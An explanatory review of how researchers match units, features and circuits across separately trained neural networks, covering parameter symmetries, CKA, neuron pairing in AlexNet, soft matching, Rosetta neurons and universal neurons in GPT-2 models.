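# Matching features and circuits across neural networks: one-to-one, linear and distribution-dependent correspondences

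## What it means for two networks to match

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data. Two networks of the same design that start training from different random weights (different "seeds") end up with different weights but often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier from different random weights, and all four classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the validation images correctly. Similar accuracy doesn't establish whether the copies work in similar ways internally. To find out, researchers try to match the networks by looking for a rule that maps the internal parts of one onto those of another, then measuring how well the rule holds.

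Two networks can match in at least three senses. They may carry the same information, so that the same facts about an input can be recovered from the internal activations of either. They may have the same features, representing the same properties of the input as separate items. Or they may run the same computation, combining those features in the same steps to produce an output. Evidence that two networks carry the same information does not establish that they have the same features, and evidence that they have the same features does not establish that they run the same computation.

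### Units, features and circuits

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each number the layer outputs is the activation of one unit, or neuron, on the given input. A layer with 500 units therefore turns every input into 500 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 500 axes, one for each unit. This space is called the layer's activation space.

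Transformers, the design behind most large language models, also have a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers and the original embedding, the vector that initially represents a token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this sum through a matrix of weights and adds its result back through another. Importantly for matching, no nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates one by one.

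A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of units. Sometimes the direction aligns with a single unit. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, they found a family of units that each respond to curves in one orientation. But they also found a unit there that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. A researcher who matches that unit to one in another network is therefore matching several features at once.

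Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for taking such bundles apart. An SAE is a separate, small model that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector x from those strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature i, and dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder. Training penalises reconstruction error and large totals of fᵢ, so only a few features are active on any one input. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of 24,576 features for activation spaces of 768 dimensions. They also found that two SAEs trained on the same model do not fully agree, since each SAE's training has its own random seed. Some of the disagreement between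 two networks' dictionaries therefore comes from the SAEs rather than the networks.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In their example from InceptionV1, a curve detector is connected to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer by positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. To match two circuits, a researcher has to match the connections as well as the features, and then show, usually by intervening on the parts, that the two circuits perform the same function.

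### Why unit 7 need not be unit 7

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which compute the same function, and training from a random start does not favor any one of them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey changes of this kind, which they call parameter symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The strictest kind leaves the network's output the same on every possible input.

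*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a single ReLU unit can also be rescaled. Because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The size of a ReLU unit's activation therefore means nothing by itself. A tanh unit allows only a change of sign, applied to its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together.

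Rotating a ReLU layer, by contrast, does change the function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only linear transformations that give the same result whether applied before or after a layer of ReLUs are reorderings combined with positive rescalings of single units. For example, suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, and a transformation replaces two values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Applying ReLU first gives 1 and 0, which the transformation turns into about 0.71 and 0.71. Applying the transformation first and then ReLU gives 0 and about 1.41. Because ReLU makes the function depend on the layer's particular axes, it is sensible to look for unit-to-unit matches there.

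Nothing like this fixes the axes of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that one could rotate the stream by rotating every matrix that interacts with it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*, which presents a method for shrinking language models. Any rotation can be applied to the embeddings and to every matrix that writes into the stream, with its inverse applied to every matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that produces the final output. Between writing and reading, the model normalises each vector. If it uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its length, normalising leaves the rotation intact, because rotating a vector does not change its length. The inverse then cancels the rotation, and the model's outputs do not change.

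The theorem depends on the details of the architecture. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation generally changes. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies a design in which the rotation fails outright. Some models normalise a layer's output and multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor before adding the result to the stream, and a rotation mixes coordinates that have different factors.

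Training may also make some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, even though the network could compute the same function if none did. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the coordinates of trained transformers have special significance, contrary to the symmetry argument. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each dimension.

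Other symmetries change how many units a layer has. One can split a unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that a broad class of symmetries reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. By combining these operations, they built networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. They also found networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated patterns. Because they constructed the networks with the same function, their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such networks. They also give conditions under which choosing the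 smallest-norm weights that compute a given function removes this freedom in the similarity patterns. Still, comparing activations alone cannot determine whether two networks run the same computation.

### Four mappings, from strict to loose

To compare two layers, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. A match is then a transformation that turns one table into the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stress that the choice of permitted transformations decides which layers count as equivalent. Four choices matter most:

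| Mapping | What it does | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Pairs every unit with exactly one unit of a layer of the same width | The order of the units |
| Injective map into a wider layer | Sends every unit to a different unit and leaves some units of the wider layer unpaired | Order, and the extra units |
| Rotation (including reflection) | Turns the whole space, keeping all distances and angles between activation vectors | Order, and the choice of axes |
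| General linear map | Predicts each unit as any weighted sum of the other layer's units, usually plus a constant | Order, axes, the scale of each direction, and a constant shift |

Every permutation is also a rotation in this broad sense, and every rotation is a linear map. The injective map extends the permutation to layers of unequal width. Rotations also extend to unequal widths. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a rectangular matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors can map a transformer's residual stream into a wider one without changing the function the network computes.

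Rescaling single units does not fit neatly into the order. Neither a strict permutation nor a rotation allows it, yet it is harmless for ReLU units. Li and colleagues therefore paired units by correlation, which does not depend on scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any invertible matrix is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, so a measure that is unaffected by both rotation and stretching is unaffected by every invertible linear map.

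"Injective" has two uses in this literature. It can describe a one-to-one match, which sends different units to different units, or a map that sends different activation vectors to different activation vectors. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses the second sense when it defines "weak alignment" through an injective affine map that may mix units freely. Its "strong alignment" requires the units themselves to correspond, up to scale for ReLU.

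Finding the best mapping between two networks is relatively easy. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding the best permutation is a standard assignment problem and that the best rotation has a closed-form solution. Researchers fit linear maps with ordinary regression, which is not symmetric, so network A may predict network B better than B predicts A.

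Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced one of the early linear measures, argue that any invertible linear map should count as no difference, because the next layer's weights could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that scale carries information. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to two networks that agree only in those directions and to two that agree only in minor ones. They also prove that such a measure is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it then generally gives every pair of layers the same score.

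### A score without a map

Their alternative was centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each unit's average from its column, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent description may be easier to picture. For each network, compute the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives a square table of how similar the network's activations are from input to input. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either layer or multiplying all its activations by one number leaves the score unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others generally alters it.

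CKA measures how similar two networks' representations are, but it doesn't provide a map between them. A value of 0.9 does not show which unit or direction in Y corresponds to a given unit in X, and it can't be used to feed one network's activations into the other's later layers (a test known as stitching). *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between measuring how well two systems agree and bridging them, which means establishing a correspondence that others can use.

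### Four small networks

Suppose network A has two units whose activations are simply x1 and x2, two numbers that describe the input. Three other networks also have two units each. B has 2·x2 and x1. C has (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. D has x1 in both units. If x1 and x2 vary independently and by equal amounts, the comparison with A comes out as follows:

| Network | Correlations in the best one-to-one pairing | Share of A's variance that a linear map predicts | CKA with A |
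|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 and 1 | 100% | 0.86 |
| C | 0.71 and 0.71 | 100% | 1 |
| D | 1 and 0 | 50% | 0.71 |

B is A with its units reordered and one unit's activations doubled. Its units match A's one-to-one, and if they are ReLU units, halving the doubled unit's outgoing weights makes the two networks interchangeable. B still has a lower CKA score with A than C does, because doubling one unit stretches the activation space in one direction.

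C is A rotated and reflected. No unit of C correlates with any unit of A above about 0.71 in absolute value, so pairing units gives a mediocre match. But C carries all the information in A, and a linear map recovers it exactly. Adding C's two units and dividing by √2 returns x1, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 returns x2. Whether C has the same features as A depends on the definition of a feature. If features are directions, C has both x1 and x2, along its diagonals, but it has neither if features must be individual units. C could be part of a residual stream, but not the output of a ReLU layer, because its second unit is negative whenever x2 exceeds x1.

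D was trained only on inputs with x1 = x2, so its training never required it to tell the two apart. On the input (3, 3), both A and D have activations (3, 3), and every measure in the table would give a perfect score on any set of inputs like those in D's training data. But on the input (3, 0), A has activations (3, 0), while D still has (3, 3).

### Three distributions behind every match

D's failure shows why a claim that two networks match is incomplete unless it specifies the data. Three distributions are involved: each network's training data (which may differ between the two), the inputs used to fit the map, and the inputs used to test it. Yamins and Nayebi, for example, define two networks as weakly equivalent on a stated set of inputs.

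The training data determine which features a network represents. D has no information about x2 beyond what x1 provides, and no map can recover the rest. Which map the researcher finds also depends on the inputs used for fitting. Suppose a linear map from A to D is fitted on inputs where x1 = x2. Predicting D's first unit requires weights w1 and w2 such that w1·x1 + w2·x2 = x1, and on these inputs any two weights that add up to 1 do this perfectly. The weights 1 and 0 are correct on all inputs, but ½ and ½ fit these inputs just as well, and regression software that breaks ties in favour of small weights will return them. On the input (3, 0), the correct weights give 3, which is D's true activation, while the equal weights give 1.5. Only test inputs with x1 ≠ x2 can expose the error. Including such inputs in the fit would correct this map, but it would not help a map from D to A recover x2.

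Testing on fresh inputs from the same distribution guards against overfitting. A linear map from 4,096 units can usually reproduce any target on 1,000 inputs, so a perfect fit on those inputs is no evidence of a match. But fresh inputs with x1 = x2 would not have exposed D. Exposing it requires testing on inputs outside the distribution used to fit the map.

The symmetries of ReLU layers and residual streams hold for every input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from transformations that preserve only a network's average loss over one distribution. Two networks related by such a transformation should perform similarly on data from that distribution but may perform differently on other data.

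### The universality hypothesis

Much of the interest in matching comes from a conjecture by Olah and colleagues that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this universality and offered it as speculation, alongside their claims about features and circuits. They compared the three claims to those Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

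Whether two networks match determines whether an explanation of one carries over to the other. Explaining even a small part of a network is slow work. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and they gave seven separate arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves. If other networks contain the same features and circuits, much of this work need not be repeated for each new model. Wang and colleagues divide the question by whether the models differ in training settings, size, architecture, or the language or medium of their data. At least for architecture, they expect the answer to lie between identical mechanisms and wholly separate ones.

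The hypothesis also comes in different strengths. In their course notes *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) contrast two versions. The "platonic representation hypothesis" holds that networks are converging on the same similarities between inputs, which is the kind of agreement CKA measures. Work on "Rosetta neurons" looks for single units in different models that respond to the same pattern. In the small networks, the kind of match determines whether a claim about A carries over to the others. The statement "unit 2 tracks x2" is true of A, and it is true of B once "unit 2" is replaced with its counterpart, "unit 1". No unit in C tracks x2, even though C's CKA with A is perfect, so a researcher must restate the claim in terms of a direction. For D, the statement holds on all the training data but fails on inputs where x1 and x2 differ.

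## Pairing neurons in image networks trained from different random starts

The most direct way to test whether two networks have the same features is to look for counterparts of one network's units in the other. Li and colleagues did this with their four image classifiers, which follow AlexNet, an influential design from 2012. Each has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), then three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and Li and colleagues count each filter as one unit. Conv1 has 96 units, conv2 has 256, conv3 and conv4 have 384 each, and conv5 has 256. The original AlexNet split some layers into two unconnected halves so that it could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping of units would come from training.

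Li and colleagues trained all four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then ran the validation images through the networks and computed the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit in the same layer of another. A filter has one activation at each position in the image (a grid of 55 by 55 in conv1), so they computed each correlation across positions as well as images.

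Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can pair units whose activations differ greatly in strength. One conv2 unit that responds to horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8 in the first network, while similar units in two of the other networks average about 27. Correlation also measures only linear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much information one unit's activation gives about another's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

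### Best partners, with and without repeats

They paired the units of two networks, Net1 and Net2, in two ways. In semi-matching, each Net1 unit takes the Net2 unit with which it correlates most, even if another unit has already taken it. In matching, each Net2 unit can be used only once, and an algorithm finds the complete set of pairs with the highest total correlation. Suppose each network has three units with these correlations:

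| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching pairs both a1 and a2 with b1, and a3 with b2. The average correlation is 0.8, and b3 has no partner. Matching can't pair both a1 and a2 with b1. The best total comes from pairing a1 with b1, a2 with b3 and a3 with b2, which lowers the average to 0.6 because a2 hardly correlates with b3. Net2 still has a unit, b1, that tracks what a2 responds to, but the two networks have different numbers of units for it. Li and colleagues suspect that this happens in real networks. If one has six filters for faces and the other has five, matching gives the sixth an almost unrelated partner. Semi-matching also depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from Net2's units, it gives an average of 0.6, because the best available partner for b3 is a2.

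For most units in the real networks, the two methods chose the same partner. The best conv1 pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that most strongly activated the two units looked alike. The worst-matched conv1 units had no partner with a correlation above about 0.3. The share of Net1 units with no partner above 0.5 was 17 percent in conv1, 37 percent in conv2, 63 percent in conv3, 92 percent in conv4 and 75 percent in conv5.

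A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since a unit that just meets it explains only a quarter of its partner's variance. Most units in the last three convolutional layers still fall below it. Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the layers that match best, which is hard to reconcile with their report that 75 percent of conv5 units fall below 0.5. They give these percentages for only one pair of networks.

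### Predicting one unit from a few others

A unit may lack a partner because the other network does not represent the same property, or because the other network spreads that property over several units. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues dropped the one-to-one rule and fitted a linear map from each convolutional layer of one network to the same layer of the other. They added a penalty on the total size of the map's weights, a method called LASSO, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The heavier the penalty, the fewer units each prediction can use. They tried five penalties, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also fitted a map with none:

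| Layer | Error with no penalty | Lowest error at any penalty | Error with the heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The last column provides a baseline for the other errors. The heaviest penalty presumably removes nearly all of the weights, so a map that predicts almost nothing has an error of about 0.5.

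In the first two layers, a penalty of 0.001 set most weights to zero and raised the error only slightly, to 0.172 in conv1 and 0.392 in conv2. With a somewhat heavier penalty in conv1, each prediction used 4.7 units on average and the error was 0.235. In conv2, the 0.001 penalty left an average of 2.5 units per prediction. This smaller average doesn't mean that conv2 matches better, because the penalties differ and conv2's error of 0.392 is not far below that of a nearly empty map.

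Li and colleagues related these results to a long-running debate about whether networks use a local code, in which single units represent features, or a distributed code, in which many units represent a feature together. They took good one-to-one matches as a sign of a local code, since separately trained networks had learned the same individual units. Units that could be predicted from a few others suggested a "slightly distributed" code. If accurate prediction had required a dense map, they would have called the code fully distributed, with single units serving only as axes of a larger space. They concluded that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes, though the errors support this more strongly for conv1 than for conv2.

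They drew no firm conclusion about conv3 to conv5, where even the map without a penalty predicted poorly. Their table suggests that this was partly due to poor fitting. A map without a penalty can use the same weights as a penalised one, yet it had a higher error than the best penalised map in every layer, and in conv5 it did worse than the nearly empty map. Either the fit was incomplete after 4,500 training steps or it had overfitted. These layers may therefore have more in common than the experiment could detect.

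A third method grouped the units of both networks by their correlations, without requiring the groups to be the same size. In one group, four units from Net1 and three from Net2 all responded to green objects.

### Groups that match only as a whole

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set out to replace such heuristics with an exact theory of matching groups. They represent each unit by the vector of its activations on a fixed set of inputs. A group of units spans a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of the group's vectors. Group X in one network and group Y in the other form an exact match if they span the same subspace. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it could obtain any weighted sum of X's activations from Y's instead. In an approximate match, the vector z of each unit in either group need only lie within a distance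 ε‖z‖ of the other group's subspace, where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so every pair of layers has one largest match that contains all the others. A match is simple if it cannot be assembled from smaller matches. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that every match is a union of simple ones. Among the four small networks described earlier, A and B have two simple matches, each containing one unit from each network. A and its rotated copy C have only one, which contains both units of both networks. Many small simple matches would therefore indicate that individual units correspond across two networks, while large ones would indicate that only groups of units do.

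Simple matches can also overlap. Suppose one network has units x1 and x2, and another has x1 and x1 + x2. The two x1 units match on their own. The remaining units, x2 and x1 + x2, match only when the x1 units are included, so all four units together also form a simple match.

To find the largest match, Wang, Hu and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the units in both layers. It repeatedly deletes any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot predict within the tolerance, until there are none left to delete. They applied it to VGG and ResNet classifiers, two families of convolutional networks deeper than AlexNet, using five seeds for each experiment. They used data from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and scored each layer by the share of its units that belong to the largest match.

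Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher, which Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute to both networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same labels. Even in those layers they found very few small simple matches, and they concluded that almost no single unit or small group learns the same thing in both networks.

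The subspace test is much stricter than the one that found strong conv1 pairs in AlexNet, so the two results need not conflict. Two units with an average activation of zero and a correlation of r match one-to-one only when the tolerance ε is at least √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 requires a tolerance of 0.44, and a correlation of 0.5 requires 0.87. Deletions can also cascade, because removing a unit from one network may leave units in the other without a good enough prediction. A low score therefore shows that the layers are not interchangeable within the tolerance, but they may still have a good deal in common. Wang, Hu and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure.

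### Soft matching for layers of unequal width

Strict matching requires the two layers to have the same width. Semi-matching does not, but it favours wide layers, since a unit tends to have a closer match when there are more candidates. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with three networks. X and Y have three units each, and Z has six, which are copies of all the units in X and Y. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a perfect score with Z, although no unit in X correlates with any in Y.

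Their alternative, soft matching, lets a unit divide itself among several partners. If the layers have N and M units and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one and unit j of the other, the score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where P is a table of non-negative shares whose rows each add up to 1/N and whose columns each add up to 1/M. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods between warehouses. Every sender must ship all its stock, every receiver must get exactly its quota, and the best plan uses the most suitable routes. Another way to read the score, given in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), is as the correlation one would expect after drawing a pair of units at random with the probabilities in P.

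When the layers are equally wide, splitting does not improve the score, which equals the average correlation under strict matching. The score for X and Z is 0.5 because each unit of X must distribute a third of the total, but its copy in Z can receive only a sixth, so half of its share must go to units uncorrelated with it. Unlike the semi-matching score, this score is the same in both directions. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to pair layers as well as units, so that it can compare networks of different depths.

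Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether separately trained networks share individual units or only the space that the units span. They gradually rotated one network's activation space from its original axes to a random set, recomputing the matching score along the way. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, whereas it should not have changed if the original axes were arbitrary. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and when they compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinear functions such as ReLU may be responsible. The test shows that units align better than chance, but many could still lack a good match.

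### Leaving some units unmatched

Soft matching still has to match every unit, including those with no counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) removes this requirement. Each row of P may add up to less than 1/N and each column to less than 1/M, while all the entries together add up to a chosen fraction s. With s = 0.6, the method finds the best match for 60 percent of the total weight and leaves the rest unmatched.

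Ordinary and partial soft matching can rank the same networks differently. In one simulation, Kapoor and colleagues compared a reference network of 100 units with two candidates. The first had counterparts for all 100 units, plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to pair the noise units with units in the reference. Partial matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

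They then compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For individual units, they generated the image that most strongly activates each one. Pairs from the best-matched 10 percent produced nearly identical images, while pairs from the worst-matched 10 percent produced clearly different ones. This is evidence that highly correlated units share a feature, but the comparison covers only the two extremes. Rotating one network's axes lowered the score at every value of s they tried, so even the best matches depend on the original axes.

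The researcher must choose s, so the method does not determine what share of units two networks have in common. Kapoor and colleagues plot the cost of the matching against the fraction left out and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. They call this a heuristic and warn that it fails when the curve is smooth. A unit left unmatched in one network may still have its feature represented in the other. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models may contain the same features but arrange them differently across their units.

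### Rosetta neurons

Networks of quite different designs also share some units. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared image generators with networks that analyse images, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They ran each generator's images through the other networks and correlated the activations of units from all layers across images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including recognisable objects, parts of objects, colours and contours. The method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. It can also pick up misleading correlations. In one picture of a dog whose tongue was not visible, the matched "tongue" units in two networks still responded where the tongue would normally be.

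Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, later applied a stricter rule to vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Under this rule, two units match only if each is the other's single closest match. This time the generators were one-step diffusion models, and the method worked. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60 percent. The rule compares ranks and sets no minimum correlation, so a unit's closest match could still be a poor one. But untrained networks yielded few pairs and no consistent growth with size, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the trend.

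### From matched units to merged weights

Li and colleagues also suggested that pairing up units might make it possible to average the weights of separately trained networks, which does not work well when done directly. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered one network's units to align with another's, either by comparing activations, as Li and colleagues had, or by comparing the weights themselves. For sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they could then blend the two sets of weights in any proportion without increasing the loss. This is a more demanding test than correlation because the blended weights have to work together through every layer, but the result concerns only average loss on CIFAR-10.

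Reordering units is not enough to align two transformers, because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* therefore also allows rotations and other linear maps. It reports that this gives paths between separately trained vision transformers, and between separately trained GPT-2 models, along which the loss rises little or not at all.

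## Neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models

Transformers also have units with their own nonlinearity, in their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. These layers alternate with the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a smooth relative of ReLU such as GELU, multiplies the result by a fixed vector of output weights, and adds it back to the stream. Rotating the stream does not change the neurons' activations, so researchers can look for one-to-one matches between neurons even though the stream itself has no fixed axes.

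In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across separately trained replications of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used five models the size of GPT2-small (36,864 neurons in 12 layers) and five the size of GPT2-medium (98,304 neurons in 24 layers), with each model of a given size trained from a different random seed. They also ran some of the experiments on Pythia-160M, another language model with as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small. Because the models in each comparison differed only in their seed, they expected to find more in common than they would between models of different designs.

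### Correlation above a rotated baseline

Like Li and colleagues with their image classifiers, they looked for neurons whose activations correlate. But they compared neurons from all layers, which meant nearly 10 billion correlations for each pair of medium models. Storing the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those at the end. The inputs were 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, whereas the GPT-2 models had been trained on OpenWebText.

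The best of 98,304 correlations may be fairly high by luck alone. Two models that carry similar information will also have correlated activations whichever axes one uses. To allow for both effects, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and found each neuron's best correlation with the new axes. A neuron's excess correlation is the amount by which its real partners beat this baseline:

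ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here M is the set of the four other models, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its correlation with axis j of the rotated version of m. A neuron whose best partners have an average correlation of 0.8 and whose baseline is 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. A neuron with 0.75 and 0.35 has an excess of only 0.4, even though its partners are almost as strongly correlated with it. "Chance" here means an arbitrary choice of axes, as in Khosla and Williams's rotation test, so a low excess does not show that the other models lack the information the neuron carries.

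Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons qualified, which is 1.27 percent of the total, although the paper gives 1.23 percent. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M and GPT2-small have the same number of neurons.

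A universal neuron's best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar of the four models than in the least similar, so the matches did not depend on one unusually similar model. The best-matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths.

This procedure is semi-matching, since several neurons can have the same partner. Requiring a different partner for each could not raise the number of universal neurons, and might lower it a good deal, because many of them have near-duplicates within their own model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But few of the apparent duplicates have the same weights. They may respond alike to a common feature but differently to rarer ones, or they may compute the same feature with independent errors that partly cancel out.

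### What universal neurons respond to

For most neurons that failed the test, the weighted sum before the nonlinearity roughly followed a bell curve. The universal neurons' sums were usually negative and occasionally very large, so these neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. They had large negative constants (biases), which help to keep them inactive, and larger weights than most neurons in their layer. Training penalised large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues took the larger weights as a sign that these neurons matter to the model. Because a few tokens with large activations dominate the correlation between two such neurons, the neurons can correlate strongly while differing on weaker activations.

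Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token by some property, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains. Unigram neurons, the most common family, respond to one word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

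Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, or to the position in the text regardless of its content. Syntax neurons respond to properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, including places in Japan and medical writing. A correlation computed on text with no medical writing could not show that two models share a medical neuron. Gurnee and colleagues applied this analysis to the universal neurons, so it does not show how interpretable the rest are.

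### What the neurons do

They also studied each neuron's effect on the model's predictions by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, some lower the scores of such a set, and some raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of these three types.

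In all five medium models, neurons that raise a set of scores become more common after the halfway point, then neurons that lower them outnumber them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show much the same pattern. Separately trained models therefore have similar numbers of each type at similar depths. Because this comparison does not pair neurons across models, that could be true even if no individual neuron had a close counterpart.

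Gurnee and colleagues intervened on particular neurons to test what they do. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. They suspected it worked through LayerNorm, which divides the final residual stream by its spread. Adding a large vector that has no direct effect on the scores increases the spread, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the scores move closer together. When they set the neuron's activation to larger values, the spread rose sharply and the model's predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They compared the neuron with twenty randomly chosen ones.

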